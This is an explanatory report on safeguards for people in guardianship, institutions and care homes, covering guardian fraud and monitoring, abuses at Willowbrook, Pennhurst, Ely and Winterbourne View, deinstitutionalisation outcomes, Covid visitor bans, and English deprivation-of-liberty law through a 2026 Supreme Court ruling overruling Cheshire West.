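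Some evidence suggests that guardianship isn't the main route to exploitation. Teaster and colleagues reviewed press accounts and found that financial exploitation involved a misused power of attorney more often than a guardianship, and that the exploiter was more often a relative or caregiver who was not a guardian. A case reported by GAO partly fits this pattern. A Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery took more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and kept him in a filthy basement. Officials told GAO that there was no probate hearing because the man appeared to have agreed to the documents giving the driver control. The prosecutor suspected that many of the signatures were not his.

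Courts often remedy cases like that by appointing a guardian. If a son uses a power of attorney to empty his mother's account, and she no longer understands what he is doing, a conservator can cancel his authority, close the account and sue for the money. Somebody also has to decide for a patient who has no relatives and can't consent to leaving hospital for a care home. When Parks left Nevada, the county's public guardian, an already overburdened government office, had to take over the people she had abandoned.

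Many guardians are unpaid relatives with no training in accounting. Courts would drive some of them away by treating them like Parks, and some state officials told Teaster and colleagues that heavier reporting duties might have the same effect. But relatives also steal, and some officials said family guardians accounted for most of the possible fraud cases they had investigated.

### Does monitoring work?

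A Florida grand jury complained about poor monitoring of guardians in 1982, and the Associated Press exposed the same problem nationally in 1987. States have since passed many laws, but Teaster and colleagues still found marked gaps between those laws and what courts do. These gaps matter more because courts seldom restore anyone's rights, so a bad guardian can stay in place for years.

By April 2018, a Texas audit project with three employees and a budget of $250,000 had reviewed more than 27,000 guardianship cases in 27 counties, at about $9 a case. In 43% of them the guardian had not met the reporting rules, and most of those guardians were relatives or friends. Missing paperwork isn't theft, but the reviewers also regularly found unauthorised withdrawals and gifts. The audits found problems that courts had missed, but the project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much money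 the audits saved.

In Minnesota, conservators file their accounts online and professional auditors check them. State chief justices and court administrators wrote to the Senate committee that other states had tried to copy the system but none had succeeded, mainly because of the cost.

Audits can only catch problems that show up in guardians' accounts. A visitor sent by the court can notice bedsores or a cold room, or learn that the client hasn't seen the guardian for months. Utah and Indiana train volunteers for this, but most states have no such programme. Visits can also come too late. In Alaska, a court visitor discovered that a company had been buying mental health services for a veteran at 1,500% above the necessary price. But the court didn't send her until December 1996, and his $90,000 inheritance had run out by 1995.

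Courts can also require a bond, a form of insurance that repays the victim if the guardian steals. In GAO's cases, guardians who had spent the money often couldn't return it.

| Guardian | Ordered to repay | Repaid by mid-2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant, Colorado | Over $2.5 million | $4,366 |
| Taxi driver, Missouri | $640,820 | Nothing, as of February 2010 |
| Lawyer, New York | $403,149 | Nothing |
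| Lawyer, Connecticut | Over $120,000 | All but $48,557 |
| Lawyer, Washington, D.C. | $97,000 | $70,000, by the companies that had issued her bond |
| Temporary employee of a public guardian, California | $93,344 | $70,000 |

A bond doesn't directly prevent theft, but the companies that issue bonds often check an applicant's credit history, which the certifying bodies in GAO's test did not do. Courts don't always confirm that a guardian has a bond.

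A lawyer can demand evidence when everyone else treats the protected person's objections as symptoms. KNPR's *Guardianship System Still Under Scrutiny* (2019) reports that Nevada's supreme court set up a commission after the Las Vegas scandal. The commission recommended a lawyer for every protected person, and the state made this law in 2017. A Pennsylvania law that took effect in 2024 also gives a lawyer to everyone facing a guardianship petition. The right seems worth having, but much depends on the lawyer. The lawyers in Virginia's commitment hearings rarely challenged the examiner, and Spears's conservatorship continued even though she had a lawyer throughout.

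Nevada paired its reform with enforcement, including a ten-person unit in the attorney general's office. Palm Beach County in Florida has its own auditors and a fraud hotline. Outside investigators have an advantage over the judge who appointed the guardian, because that judge would have to admit a mistake.

No study has compared the rate of abuse before and after any of these reforms, or between places with and without them. An undated page from the National Center for State Courts' *Red Flags* says that no scientific study has established which warning signs predict abuse, so courts rely on lists that experts have drawn up from experience. According to NAELA, an association of elder-law attorneys, GAO's view is that courts with little money hesitate to pay for monitoring that nobody has proved effective. Proving it is also difficult, because a county that improves its monitoring will at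 first uncover more abuse and so seem worse than one that doesn't.

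## What went wrong in large institutions, and what followed their closure?

Few outsiders see how a guardian's clients live, and for most of the twentieth century even fewer saw inside the large institutions where American states and the British health service kept people with mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities. Officials ran these places to look after people who couldn't look after themselves, but journalists, courts and committees of inquiry later found that residents were often in danger from neglect, each other and the staff.

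### Willowbrook and Pennhurst

Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, held people with intellectual disabilities, many of them children. According to SNAC, a database of archival records, it was the only state school that took children under five, and it had the highest share of Black and Hispanic residents of any state school. Some residents came from other state schools. Parents had few alternatives, since public schools could still refuse children with intellectual disabilities.

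The government knew how bad Willowbrook was, but nobody with the power to force an improvement paid attention for long enough. Robert Kennedy, then a New York senator, visited in 1965 and called it a "snake pit". The state responded with a five-year plan, but Disability Justice's *The Closing of Willowbrook* reports that after a few minor changes, conditions went back to what they had been.

Two Willowbrook doctors, William Bronston and Michael Wilkins, told families about the crowding and staff shortage, and in 1972 they brought the television reporter Geraldo Rivera onto the grounds, according to the College of Staten Island. The doctor who contacted Rivera had recently lost his job for speaking out, according to Access Press. Millions of viewers saw children lying naked on the floor, many in their own faeces. Willowbrook then had 5,400 residents, according to the American Civil Liberties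 Union.

Parents sued that March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nysarc & Parisi v. Carey* records that in 1973 the judge refused to release the residents or close the school, but ordered the state to protect their physical safety. The parties settled in 1975, and the school closed in 1987. The New York Civil Liberties Union says that monitoring will continue until the last resident covered by the case has died.

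Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution about 30 miles from Philadelphia, is much more fully documented because federal judge Raymond Broderick heard 32 days of evidence about it. His findings are in *Halderman v. Pennhurst State School & Hospital* (1978), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Pennhurst had about 1,230 residents, down from nearly 4,000 in the early 1960s. Three-quarters had severe or profound intellectual disabilities. Parents or guardians had placed about half of the residents there, and courts had committed the rest. The average stay was 21 years.

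Broderick thought most of the staff were dedicated, but there were too few of them. The average resident had an hour and a half of organised activity on weekdays and none at weekends. Staff used restraints because they had no time for anything else. One woman who injured herself spent 720 of the 744 hours of August 1976 in restraints, and she eventually blinded herself. After staff finally enrolled her in occupational therapy, she could spend up to four hours a day out of restraints. The parents of Linda Taub, who was blind but could walk, found her strapped into a wheelchair with a straitjacket. An employee explained that this let staff know exactly where she was.

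The institution failed even to protect its residents. In January 1977 alone, staff recorded 833 minor injuries and 25 major ones. Terri Lee Halderman, who brought the case, could say a few words when she arrived at age twelve. Eleven years later she had lost several teeth, suffered a fractured jaw and no longer spoke. Residents who took a social skills test more than once lost an average of 7.5 points during their stay.

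Officials again knew about the conditions. A Philadelphia television reporter had shown Pennhurst's wards to viewers in 1968, and in 1970 the state set aside $21 million for community facilities meant to let 900 residents leave. By April 1977, only 37 had directly benefited, partly because the state paid the whole cost of keeping someone at Pennhurst, whereas a county had to pay 10% of the cost of some services nearer home.

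### Ely Hospital

In November 1967, Ely Hospital in Cardiff, a former workhouse, had three doctors for 600 patients. The Socialist Health Association's *The Hospital*, a chapter from the official inquiry, lists 461 people with intellectual disabilities, 129 of them children, and 124 people with mental illnesses, most of them apparently elderly.

A member of the nursing staff, whom the inquiry called XY, complained to the News of the World, a Sunday newspaper, which forwarded his complaints to the Minister of Health in July 1967. The government set up a committee under the barrister Geoffrey Howe. The committee published its findings in the Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Allegations of Ill-Treatment of Patients* (1969).

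The committee confirmed much of what XY alleged. Nurses had slapped a young man with epilepsy. Two others had wounded a patient in the scalp, and one of them had stitched the cut without calling a doctor. Staff had shut an elderly man in a bolted room for long periods and had eaten food meant for patients. Even so, the committee attributed most of the rough treatment to old-fashioned methods and lack of training among staff, few of whom had seen nursing done any other way (Socialist Health Association, *Chapter 13 of Report on Ely Hospital*).

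Staff who objected suffered for it. After one nurse reported a colleague for ill-treating a patient, managers changed the nurse's hours until he had little choice but to resign. Another lost his job after the man whose violence he had witnessed made a charge against him that the committee found to be false.

A doctor from the regional hospital board visited Ely Hospital 20 or 30 times in three years but never reported on the quality of care, because the board's officers believed they had no right to inspect. According to the Socialist Health Association's *Chapter 12 of Report on Ely Hospital*, this was probably a misreading of the law. A national body had inspected the hospital until Parliament abolished that body in 1960, and nobody took over its inspections. The local management committee was responsible for standards but had held no regular meeting at Ely for three years. One of its senior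 members, who had recently made a long inspection, told the inquiry that he had always been "perfectly" happy with what he saw (Socialist Health Association, *The Hospital Management Committee*).

The management committee had, to its credit, pleaded for years for money to relieve the crowding. The government finally approved three new wards, but on condition that they took additional patients, which would have left the existing wards as full as before.

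The Director of Public Prosecutions brought no charges over Ely, as the Attorney-General told Parliament in 1969 (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 May 1969 vol 782 c277W*). But the scandal led the government to create a Hospital Advisory Service that year, which sent teams into long-stay hospitals.

### Winterbourne View

Forty years later, the same kind of abuse happened at Winterbourne View, a small, modern and well-funded private hospital near Bristol. It had 24 beds for adults with learning disabilities and autism, according to South Gloucestershire Council's *Serious Case Review (Winterbourne View)* (2012), and was supposed to assess and treat them so that they could go home. The National Health Service paid the owner, Castlebeck, an average of about £3,500 a week for each patient.

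In May 2011 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast undercover film of staff assaulting patients at Winterbourne View Hospital, which led to an official review, *Winterbourne View Hospital* (Flynn, 2012). Eleven former employees admitted offences, and six of them went to prison. A senior nurse had already complained to managers and to the national regulator, the Care Quality Commission, and went to the BBC after nothing happened.

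Margaret Flynn, the safeguarding specialist who led the review, criticized Castlebeck most. Community Care reports that she also found that the regulator, the NHS bodies that bought the places, the police and the council had largely failed to stop the company's failings. The council received many alerts about patients but treated each as a separate incident, so nobody asked why one small hospital produced so many. Patients had little access to independent advocates, who might have noticed the pattern. In her conclusions, reproduced in Rescare's *South Gloucesters Serious Case Review into Winterbourne now available online*, Flynn wrote that Castlebeck had "spotted a business opportunity" and that the hospital was not based on any assessment of local need. NHS buyers sent patients there regardless of national policy.

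### Why nobody stopped it

Crowding made Willowbrook, Pennhurst and Ely much worse, but Winterbourne View shows that abuse can happen without it. Isolation seems to matter more. Parents discovered many of the injuries at Pennhurst when they noticed bruises on visits, but 43% of residents had had no family contact for three years. Ely had no organised group of volunteers, partly because managers feared that volunteers would cause friction with the staff.

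Residents also depended on the people they might complain about, who fed them, washed them and decided whether they spent the evening in a locked room. Some could not speak. The Ely committee also pointed out that patients can seldom go elsewhere. A county or health authority kept paying for a bed however its occupant was treated.

Managers had reasons not to investigate too closely. The Ely committee observed that a hospital's managers had to represent patients, protect staff from unfair accusations and defend the hospital's reputation, all at once. It doubted that any system could do all three without an independent body to investigate. But Winterbourne View had an outside regulator, which suggests that independence isn't enough if the regulator relies on the provider's paperwork and doesn't follow up complaints.

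These four places became famous because they were terrible, so they can't show how many institutions were like them. But Broderick wrote that Pennhurst at its best was typical of large state institutions, and the Pennsylvania officials he questioned admitted that it did not meet minimum standards.

### Wyatt, Olmstead and the duty to treat

American courts first tried to improve institutions. *Wyatt v. Stickney* began in 1970, after Alabama laid off staff at Bryce Hospital, which had about 5,000 psychiatric patients. Judge Frank Johnson ruled that people whom a state commits for treatment have a constitutional right to treatment that gives them a realistic chance to improve, because otherwise the state takes their liberty and gives nothing in return. In 1972 he set minimum standards, including one toilet for every eight patients and an individual treatment plan for each patient. He also set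 staffing levels for Alabama's institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Broderick's opinion compares those levels, scaled to Pennhurst's size, with the staff Pennhurst had in 1975.

| Staff | *Wyatt* standard | Pennhurst, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 23 | 23 |
| Registered nurses | 95 | 54 |
| Teachers | 51 | 8 |
| Social workers | 40 | 6 |
| Physical therapists | 14 | 2 |
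| Recreation therapists | 23 | 0 |

A judge can check whether a hospital employs 95 nurses far more easily than whether it treats people well. But a hospital with enough nurses can still treat patients unkindly, and a state can meet a staffing ratio by discharging patients, which is usually cheaper than hiring nurses.

The Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), a case about a Pennhurst resident who had suffered dozens of injuries. It recognised rights to reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and enough training to secure both. But courts must presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid, which gives residents less protection where the profession's ordinary practice is the problem, as at Ely.

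Broderick went further than Johnson, concluding that no amount of improvement would make Pennhurst adequate and ordering the state to move its residents into the community. The Supreme Court twice overturned the legal basis for his order, but the parties settled, and Disability Justice dates Pennhurst's closure to 1987.

*Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) gave the move out of institutions a firmer legal basis. Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson, who had intellectual disabilities and mental illnesses, had entered a Georgia state hospital voluntarily. Their doctors decided that community programmes would suit them, but the state kept them in hospital, Curtis for nearly three more years. The Supreme Court held that needlessly isolating disabled people is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A state must offer a community place if its own professionals think one is appropriate, the person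 doesn't object, and the state can reasonably provide it given its resources and the needs of others.

The last condition is a large loophole, because a state may keep a waiting list if the list moves at a reasonable pace and the state isn't holding it back to keep its institutions full. Under *Lake v. Cameron*, a judge had to look for a milder alternative that might not exist. *Olmstead* gives the state some duty to create one, but allows it to do so slowly.

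### What happened to the people who left

American state psychiatric hospitals held about 559,000 people at their peak in the mid-1950s. In 2023 the Treatment Advocacy Center counted about 36,000 beds. Allowing for population growth, that is a fall of about 97%, from roughly 340 per 100,000 people to 11. (Testa and West (2010) put the total at 30,000 as early as the 1990s, but other counts give about 70,000 in 1994.)

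New drugs, lawsuits, disgust at the hospitals and financial incentives all contributed to the closures. From 1965 the federal Medicaid programme generally wouldn't pay for working-age adults in large psychiatric hospitals but would help pay for care elsewhere, so states saved money by moving people out. Many elderly patients went to nursing homes, where they remained largely confined.

*The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985), the most careful American study of people who left an institution, followed former Pennhurst residents into small staffed homes, most with three residents. It tracked 176 people whose everyday skills had not improved significantly between 1978 and 1980, while they still lived at Pennhurst. After they moved, their skills rose sharply, and the study estimated their gain at ten times that of similar people who had stayed. People with the most severe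 disabilities were among those who gained most. Progress levelled off in the study's final year.

The study also recorded what residents and their families wanted. In 1980, of the 56 residents who could answer questions, 39% consistently said they wanted to stay at Pennhurst and only 23% consistently said they wanted to leave. Of the 30 who had moved by the second interview, 63% wanted to stay in their new homes. Before the moves, 72% of families said they were unlikely to agree to one. Afterwards, more than 60% of the families interviewed strongly favoured community homes, up from under 20%. Someone who has lived in one place for 24 years can hardly judge an alternative they have never seen, so their satisfaction with an institution is weak evidence that it is good.

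Costs were also lower, averaging $91 a day compared with $123 at Pennhurst, but mostly because the private agencies paid their workers less. Conroy and Bradley expected some of that saving to disappear.

Studies of Californians with intellectual disabilities who left state institutions in the 1990s found higher death rates than among comparable people who had stayed. Other researchers disputed whether the comparison properly accounted for differences in health. Even if it didn't, small homes need a reliable way to notice illness in residents who can't describe pain.

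For psychiatric patients, the best evidence comes from the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS), which the psychiatrist Julian Leff led in London. It followed 670 long-stay patients who left Friern and Claybury hospitals between 1985 and 1993, mostly for staffed houses. Five years after discharge, 523 were still alive, and about 90% of them lived in the community. A third of the original group had been readmitted at least once. The patients' symptoms had changed little, but they had more friends and more practical skills, and most wanted to stay where they were. Few became homeless or got into trouble with the police. The death rate was similar to that of comparable psychiatric patients elsewhere.

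Italy's Law 180 of 1978, which grew out of the psychiatrist Franco Basaglia's work in Gorizia and Trieste, barred new admissions to mental hospitals and sent people in crisis to general-hospital units of no more than 15 beds. Mental hospitals housed some 78,000 people that year, and nearly all the hospitals had closed by about 2000. Involuntary admissions fell from more than 20,000 a year to under 9,000 by 2015, and the national suicide rate did not rise. Regions differed widely, however, and families provided much of the care in places that were slow to build community services. The law also left hospitals for mentally ill offenders open for almost four more decades.

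### Did prisons and the streets replace hospitals?

In 1939 the British scientist Lionel Penrose compared 18 European countries and found that those with more mental-hospital beds had fewer prisoners. The Penrose hypothesis is that a society confines a roughly constant number of people, so closing mental hospitals leads to more prisoners. American history seems at first to fit the hypothesis, since the prison population rose sharply as the hospitals emptied.

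The timing of the hospital closures does not fit the growth in imprisonment well, because most patients had left before the prison boom began around 1980. Many of them were also elderly, whereas the new prisoners were mostly young men. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* describes the work of the economists Raphael and Stoll, who estimated that deinstitutionalisation, the move of patients out of state hospitals, accounts for 4% to 7% of the growth in imprisonment between 1980 and 2000. Longer sentences and the war on drugs explain far more. Still, the number of prisoners grew by about a million in those years, so deinstitutionalisation's share is some 40,000 to 70,000 people, more than the number of state hospital beds that remain.

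*The Pendulum Swings* calls this estimate too low because it leaves out local jails, where an estimated 64% of detainees have a mental illness. Jails clearly matter, since five Californian jails reported in 1975 that their number of inmates with chronic mental illness had more than tripled over a decade. But the 64% comes from a survey that counted recent symptoms as well as diagnoses, and most of those people would never have entered a state hospital. Henry Steadman, who had followed the Baxstrom patients, later led a study that found serious mental illness in about 15% of men and 31% of women in jail. Even these figures don't show how many of them would be free if the hospitals had stayed open, or how many would have been locked up there instead.

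Testa and West link the high rate of mental illness among homeless Americans to the closures, but homelessness grew most in the 1980s, as cheap rented rooms disappeared.

The TAPS findings and the prison estimates are compatible because they describe different people. TAPS followed patients who had spent years in hospital and left with a place to live and staff to help them. The people who did worst had often left with little more than a prescription, or had fallen ill after the closures and never had a long hospital stay. Conroy and Bradley warned against applying their results to psychiatric patients who received so little support. The evidence is much better for closing a hospital and paying for what replaces it than for closing the hospital alone, as many American states did.

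### Care homes during Covid-19

In March 2020, governments deliberately closed another set of institutions, nursing and care homes, to outsiders. The US agency that regulates nursing homes told them to turn away nearly all visitors, except when a resident was dying, and to stop communal meals and group activities. English care homes also closed to visitors. Until the spring of 2021, an English resident who went out for the day generally had to isolate for the next 14 days. Many residents had the mental capacity to decide what risks to take, but the rules applied to them too.

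By January 2022, official statistics for England and Wales linked about 45,000 deaths of care-home residents to Covid-19, one in six of all resident deaths since the pandemic began. A resident's choice to see a visitor could also cause another resident's death, so barring visitors was partly a police-power restriction. It was a reasonable guess in the first weeks, when there were no vaccines and too few tests.

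Almost every home closed to visitors at once, leaving no others for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the bans prevented. They didn't keep the virus out, since staff still came and went. Chen, Chevalier and Long used location data from 50 million smartphones to trace people who spent time in more than one American nursing home after the ban. They estimated that ending these links between homes could have cut infections by 44%. In England, the government told hospitals to discharge patients into care homes that relatives could not enter. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government had acted unlawfully by failing to advise that patients without symptoms be isolated on arrival.

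The restrictions also harmed residents. In Connecticut nursing homes, the share of residents with signs of depression rose by 15% in the first months, and the share losing a lot of weight more than doubled. Infection, fear and a shortage of staff must explain part of this. But relatives often help residents to eat, and nobody replaced them.

A Dutch trial suggests that a milder rule might have worked sooner. In May 2020, 26 nursing homes let each resident have one regular visitor, with precautions, and reported no new infections over the following three weeks. The trial was small and took place when infections were falling, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened in March.

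The bans also kept out the people most likely to notice neglect, while regulators in both countries had suspended routine inspections. Since April 2024, regulations have required care homes in England to let residents receive visitors unless there are exceptional circumstances.

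## Does confinement that a person accepts still need safeguards?

Some people cannot legally consent to living in a hospital or care home but never try to leave. They may be happy there, or they may be too sedated, frightened or dependent to object. Since 1998, courts have disagreed about whether these people are confined in the legal sense. If they are, someone independent must check whether they should be there.

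The dispute began with HL, an autistic man who could not speak. He had lived in Bournewood Hospital in Surrey for about 30 years before he moved in with paid carers in 1994. In July 1997 he became agitated at his day centre and began hitting his head. A doctor sedated him, and he was readmitted to Bournewood. The psychiatrist there saw no need to detain him under the Mental Health Act because he did not resist. The hospital kept his carers from visiting at first, in case he tried to go home with them.

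HL therefore had fewer rights than a patient who resisted. A formally detained patient could apply to a tribunal, but HL could not because he was not formally detained. His carers went to court. When the Court of Appeal ruled in their favour that October, the hospital formally detained him, and he was home within six weeks.

In 1998 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled by three to two that the hospital had not detained HL before October. Lord Steyn, dissenting, called the idea that HL had been free to go "a fairy tale". The European Court of Human Rights agreed with him in *HL v United Kingdom* (2004). It found that staff had "complete and effective control" over HL without formal authority, and that he had no proper way to challenge them. This violated Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, the law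 lecturer Craig Wells concludes from the case that complying is not the same as consenting, and that the people who most need safeguards are the least able to ask for them.

### How an authorisation works

Parliament responded by adding the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards to the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and they took effect in 2009. A care home that would stop a resident with dementia if she tried to walk out must apply to the local council for authorisation. In the meantime, the home can authorise itself to keep her for seven days, and the council can extend that by another seven.

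The council has 21 days to complete six assessments, using at least two assessors, one of them a doctor. They must establish that she:

- is an adult
- has a mental disorder
- lacks the capacity to decide whether to live there
- has not validly refused the care in advance, and has no attorney or deputy who objects
- does not fall under the Mental Health Act instead
- needs the confinement to protect her from harm, and that it is proportionate and in her best interests.

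If she meets all six conditions, the council authorises the confinement for up to a year. It can attach requirements, such as a weekly trip out. It also appoints a representative, usually a relative, and she or the representative can challenge the decision in the Court of Protection with free legal aid. Confining someone in supported housing or a family home requires an order from that court instead.

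### Cheshire West and the gilded cage

The Act defines a deprivation of liberty only by reference to Article 5, so judges had to decide who needed an authorisation. In *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three people with learning disabilities. P, a man in his late thirties, lived in a shared bungalow where staff sometimes restrained him. MIG lived with a foster mother she loved and had never tried to leave. Her sister MEG lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers and staff occasionally restrained her.

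The majority ruled that all three were deprived of their liberty. Lady Hale's test, which became known as the acid test, was whether a person is under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. She argued that liberty must mean the same for everyone. If she had to live where officials chose and could go out only with an escort, nobody would doubt that she had lost her liberty, and a disability could not change that. It made no difference that a person did not object, that the home was as normal as possible or that the staff meant well, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". She also thought that people this vulnerable needed regular independent checks, and that judges should err on the side of caution to make sure they got them.

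All seven justices agreed about P, but Lords Carnwath, Hodge and Clarke dissented on the sisters. Lords Carnwath and Hodge wrote that nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a domestic setting had lost their liberty. They also pointed out that the Strasbourg court weighs many features of a person's situation and had never found a deprivation of liberty in a home like MIG's.

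The judges disagreed partly about the purpose of calling MIG confined. Lady Hale wanted someone independent to visit MIG every year, and the label was the only way to guarantee that. The dissenters thought it strange to tell a foster mother that she was detaining the young woman who called her Mummy.

### What the broad test did to the safeguards

Applications in England rose about tenfold within a year of the ruling, from roughly 14,000 to more than 137,000. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026), councils received 364,900 in the year to March 2025. They completed 353,935, more than three times as many as in 2015–16, but 118,850 were still unfinished at the end of the year, about four months' work at the same pace.

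| What happened to completed applications, 2024–25 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without any assessment | 178,140 | 50.3% |
| Partly assessed, then closed | 16,130 | 4.6% |
| Fully assessed and granted | 155,690 | 44.0% |
| Fully assessed and not granted | 3,975 | 1.1% |

Councils decided only 21.1% of standard, non-urgent applications within the 21-day legal limit, and the average completed application took 126 days. Many of the people whose cases closed without an assessment had probably left hospital, moved or died before an assessor reached them. If so, the safeguard did not protect them while they were confined.

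Councils granted 97.5% of the applications that they assessed in full, and the few that failed include cases in which the person had died or their circumstances had changed. The approval rate doesn't measure how much good the assessors' visits did, though it makes them look like a formality, much like Virginia's recommitment hearings. A home applies only when it already restricts someone, and there may be nowhere less restrictive for that person to go. An assessor can also approve a placement on condition that staff loosen the restrictions, and the approval rate leaves out those changes.

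Wales had similar delays. Nation.Cymru's *Care delays left people unlawfully deprived of their liberty in Wales* reports that councils there completed 37% of standard assessments on time in the year to March 2026, down from 43%. Inspectors concluded that the delays left many people unlawfully confined. But Blaenau Gwent and Caerphilly met the deadline in over 90% of cases, while Merthyr Tydfil had not assigned an assessor to 74% of its applications. The broad test seems to have been workable, at least in small councils that gave it enough staff.

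### The Supreme Court changes its mind

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to tell care staff that people who lack legal capacity can still consent to confinement by showing that they are content. Because this contradicted *Cheshire West*, the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether it was lawful. On 2 June 2026 seven justices, including Lord Hodge, who had dissented in *Cheshire West* in 2014, unanimously ruled that it was lawful and overruled the earlier decision.

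The UK Supreme Court held that continuous supervision and a locked door are relevant but not enough to establish a deprivation of liberty. A decision-maker must look at the person's whole situation, including the type of restriction, how long it lasts, how staff apply it and how it affects the person. How normal the home is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person objects also matter. In borderline cases, the justices compare the situation with imprisonment in a cell.

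They also separated consent from legal capacity. A person can give "valid consent" under Article 5 without passing the Mental Capacity Act's test, as long as they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer consent. Silence is weaker evidence of consent if the person takes sedatives that could suppress an objection.

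The barristers Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) show in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* how this changes the 2014 cases. The justices thought that MIG and MEG had both consented by being happy where they lived, even though MEG had outbursts and was given tranquillisers. They also thought that neither had been confined, but left P's case undecided.

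The justices also considered people who can't express any view. They reasoned that a patient in a minimally conscious state, for example, is not deprived of liberty because nobody is preventing the patient from doing anything. The same applies to someone too disabled to form a wish to leave. Article 5 now mostly protects people who object or whose wishes are in doubt.

### Why the court overruled itself

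The justices accepted that Lady Hale had wanted to guarantee regular reviews, but thought this put "the cart before the horse". Whether someone is confined is a question of fact, and a wish to protect people can't change the answer. Other laws already require councils to review people's care.

The justices also thought that the old rule showed too little respect for disabled people's opinions. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had argued that it is often hard to tell whether someone is content. The justices replied that difficulty in some cases is no reason to ignore everyone's views, including those of people who can express them clearly. The old rule could also mean intrusive assessments for someone who only wanted to be left alone at home.

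Another reason was that someone who loses an Article 5 case in Britain can take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but a council can't. If British judges read the right too generously, the European court would therefore have no chance to correct them. The 2026 ruling can't go to Strasbourg either, because it didn't decide an individual's case (Kelly and colleagues). A person who later loses protection because of it could bring their own claim.

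### Does contentment count as consent?

The three charities called the decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They said it removes independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid, which makes abuse easier to hide. But in an essay in Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*, Lorraine Currie, a mental capacity consultant, welcomed a chance of "returning us to common sense".

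Wells objects on constitutional grounds. Since Magna Carta, he argues, English law has let the state detain people only if it can give a legal reason and defend it in court. If officials can classify a person as content and therefore not detained, they owe no reason and the person has nothing to challenge. He adds that a finding of incapacity means the person can't give or withhold valid consent to their care. He also cites a Strasbourg case in which three destitute men asked the Belgian police to lock them up, and the court held that they had still not given up the protection of Article 5. In a later ruling, the court said this applies especially to people who are legally incapable of consenting. The justices quoted that passage, but reasoned that someone without legal capacity may still understand and accept their situation.

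The justices make the stronger argument about feelings. A woman with a learning disability can know whether she likes her home, and it would be odd to give her opinion no weight. But the safeguards also checked whether her placement was suitable and whether staff could restrict her less, and her contentment is much weaker evidence on those questions. Someone who has never been allowed out alone can't easily judge what more freedom would be like, just as the Pennhurst residents who wanted to stay there couldn't easily judge life elsewhere.

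HL would probably still count as confined under the 2026 test, because he was sedated and cut off from his carers, and mere compliance is not enough to show acceptance. But the hospital had recorded that he didn't object, and the new test leaves staff to make the first judgment about whether a patient objects. They may see no reason to call in anyone independent. After the ruling, a judge recalled that someone had changed records in P's case to play down concerns.

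### What courts and councils have done since

The ruling took effect immediately. *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), by the law firm Weightmans, and *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)*, in Solicitors Journal, describe four early cases, all involving people who lacked the legal capacity to decide where they lived.

| Case | Restrictions | Evidence of the person's wishes | Deprived of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|
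| Oxfordshire, P | Locked outer doors, no going out alone, 35 hours a week of one-to-one support | Told different people different things | Yes |
| Brent, Mustafa, aged 15 | Constant one-to-one supervision, restraint every 9–10 days on average | Liked living at his school | No; he validly consented |
| Salford, AR, aged 25 | One-to-one support day and night, locked outer doors, CCTV | Too unclear to count as consent | No |
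| Lancashire, BM, aged 16 | At least three staff at all times, locked doors and windows | Attached to his carers, but did not grasp the restrictions | No |

The person with the lightest supervision is the only one who kept the safeguards, partly because her wishes were in dispute, but AR and BM had not consented either. The judge in both their cases found no deprivation of liberty because the restrictions were protective and AR and BM would need similar supervision anywhere because of their conditions. He called BM's case finely balanced. Wells had warned that a test with many factors would let officials ask whether confinement is normal for a person with a given disability. These two rulings come close to that, and they suggest that a person can lose the safeguards without anyone finding that they consented.

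A person's objections still matter a great deal. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026) describes a case whose outcome depended on a person's objections to a curfew, though the observer worried that judges weren't explaining such decisions clearly enough. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026), most judgments since the ruling, which lawyers call AGNI, depend on their own facts and set no precedent.

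The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long term. In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care warns staff not to treat compliance as consent. Staff should look for signs of objection, such as pushing carers away, and consider whether the person is afraid of the consequences of complaining. If in doubt, they should still apply for authorisation. Somerset Council now has two senior members of staff make these decisions together. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* adds that valid consent to confinement doesn't count as consent to care or treatment. A resident may therefore be able to consent to living behind a locked door but not to taking medicine there.

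### Too many reviews or too few

A broad definition of confinement gave everyone it covered a right to a review, but councils couldn't complete the reviews on time. A narrow definition lets assessors spend their time on people who object, but no one has to check on those who seem content. Which definition protects more people depends on whether an objection is a good sign that something is wrong.

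Suppose 360,000 people are confined in a year, 100,000 of them object, and councils can fully assess 160,000. The table uses invented figures and counts a placement as bad if an assessor would change it.

| Who gets an assessment | Bad placements found if they affect 10% of objectors and 2% of the rest | Bad placements found if they affect 4% of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 people, whether or not they object | about 6,800 | 6,400 |
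| Only the 100,000 who object | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| All who object, plus 60,000 of the rest chosen at random | 11,200 | 6,400 |

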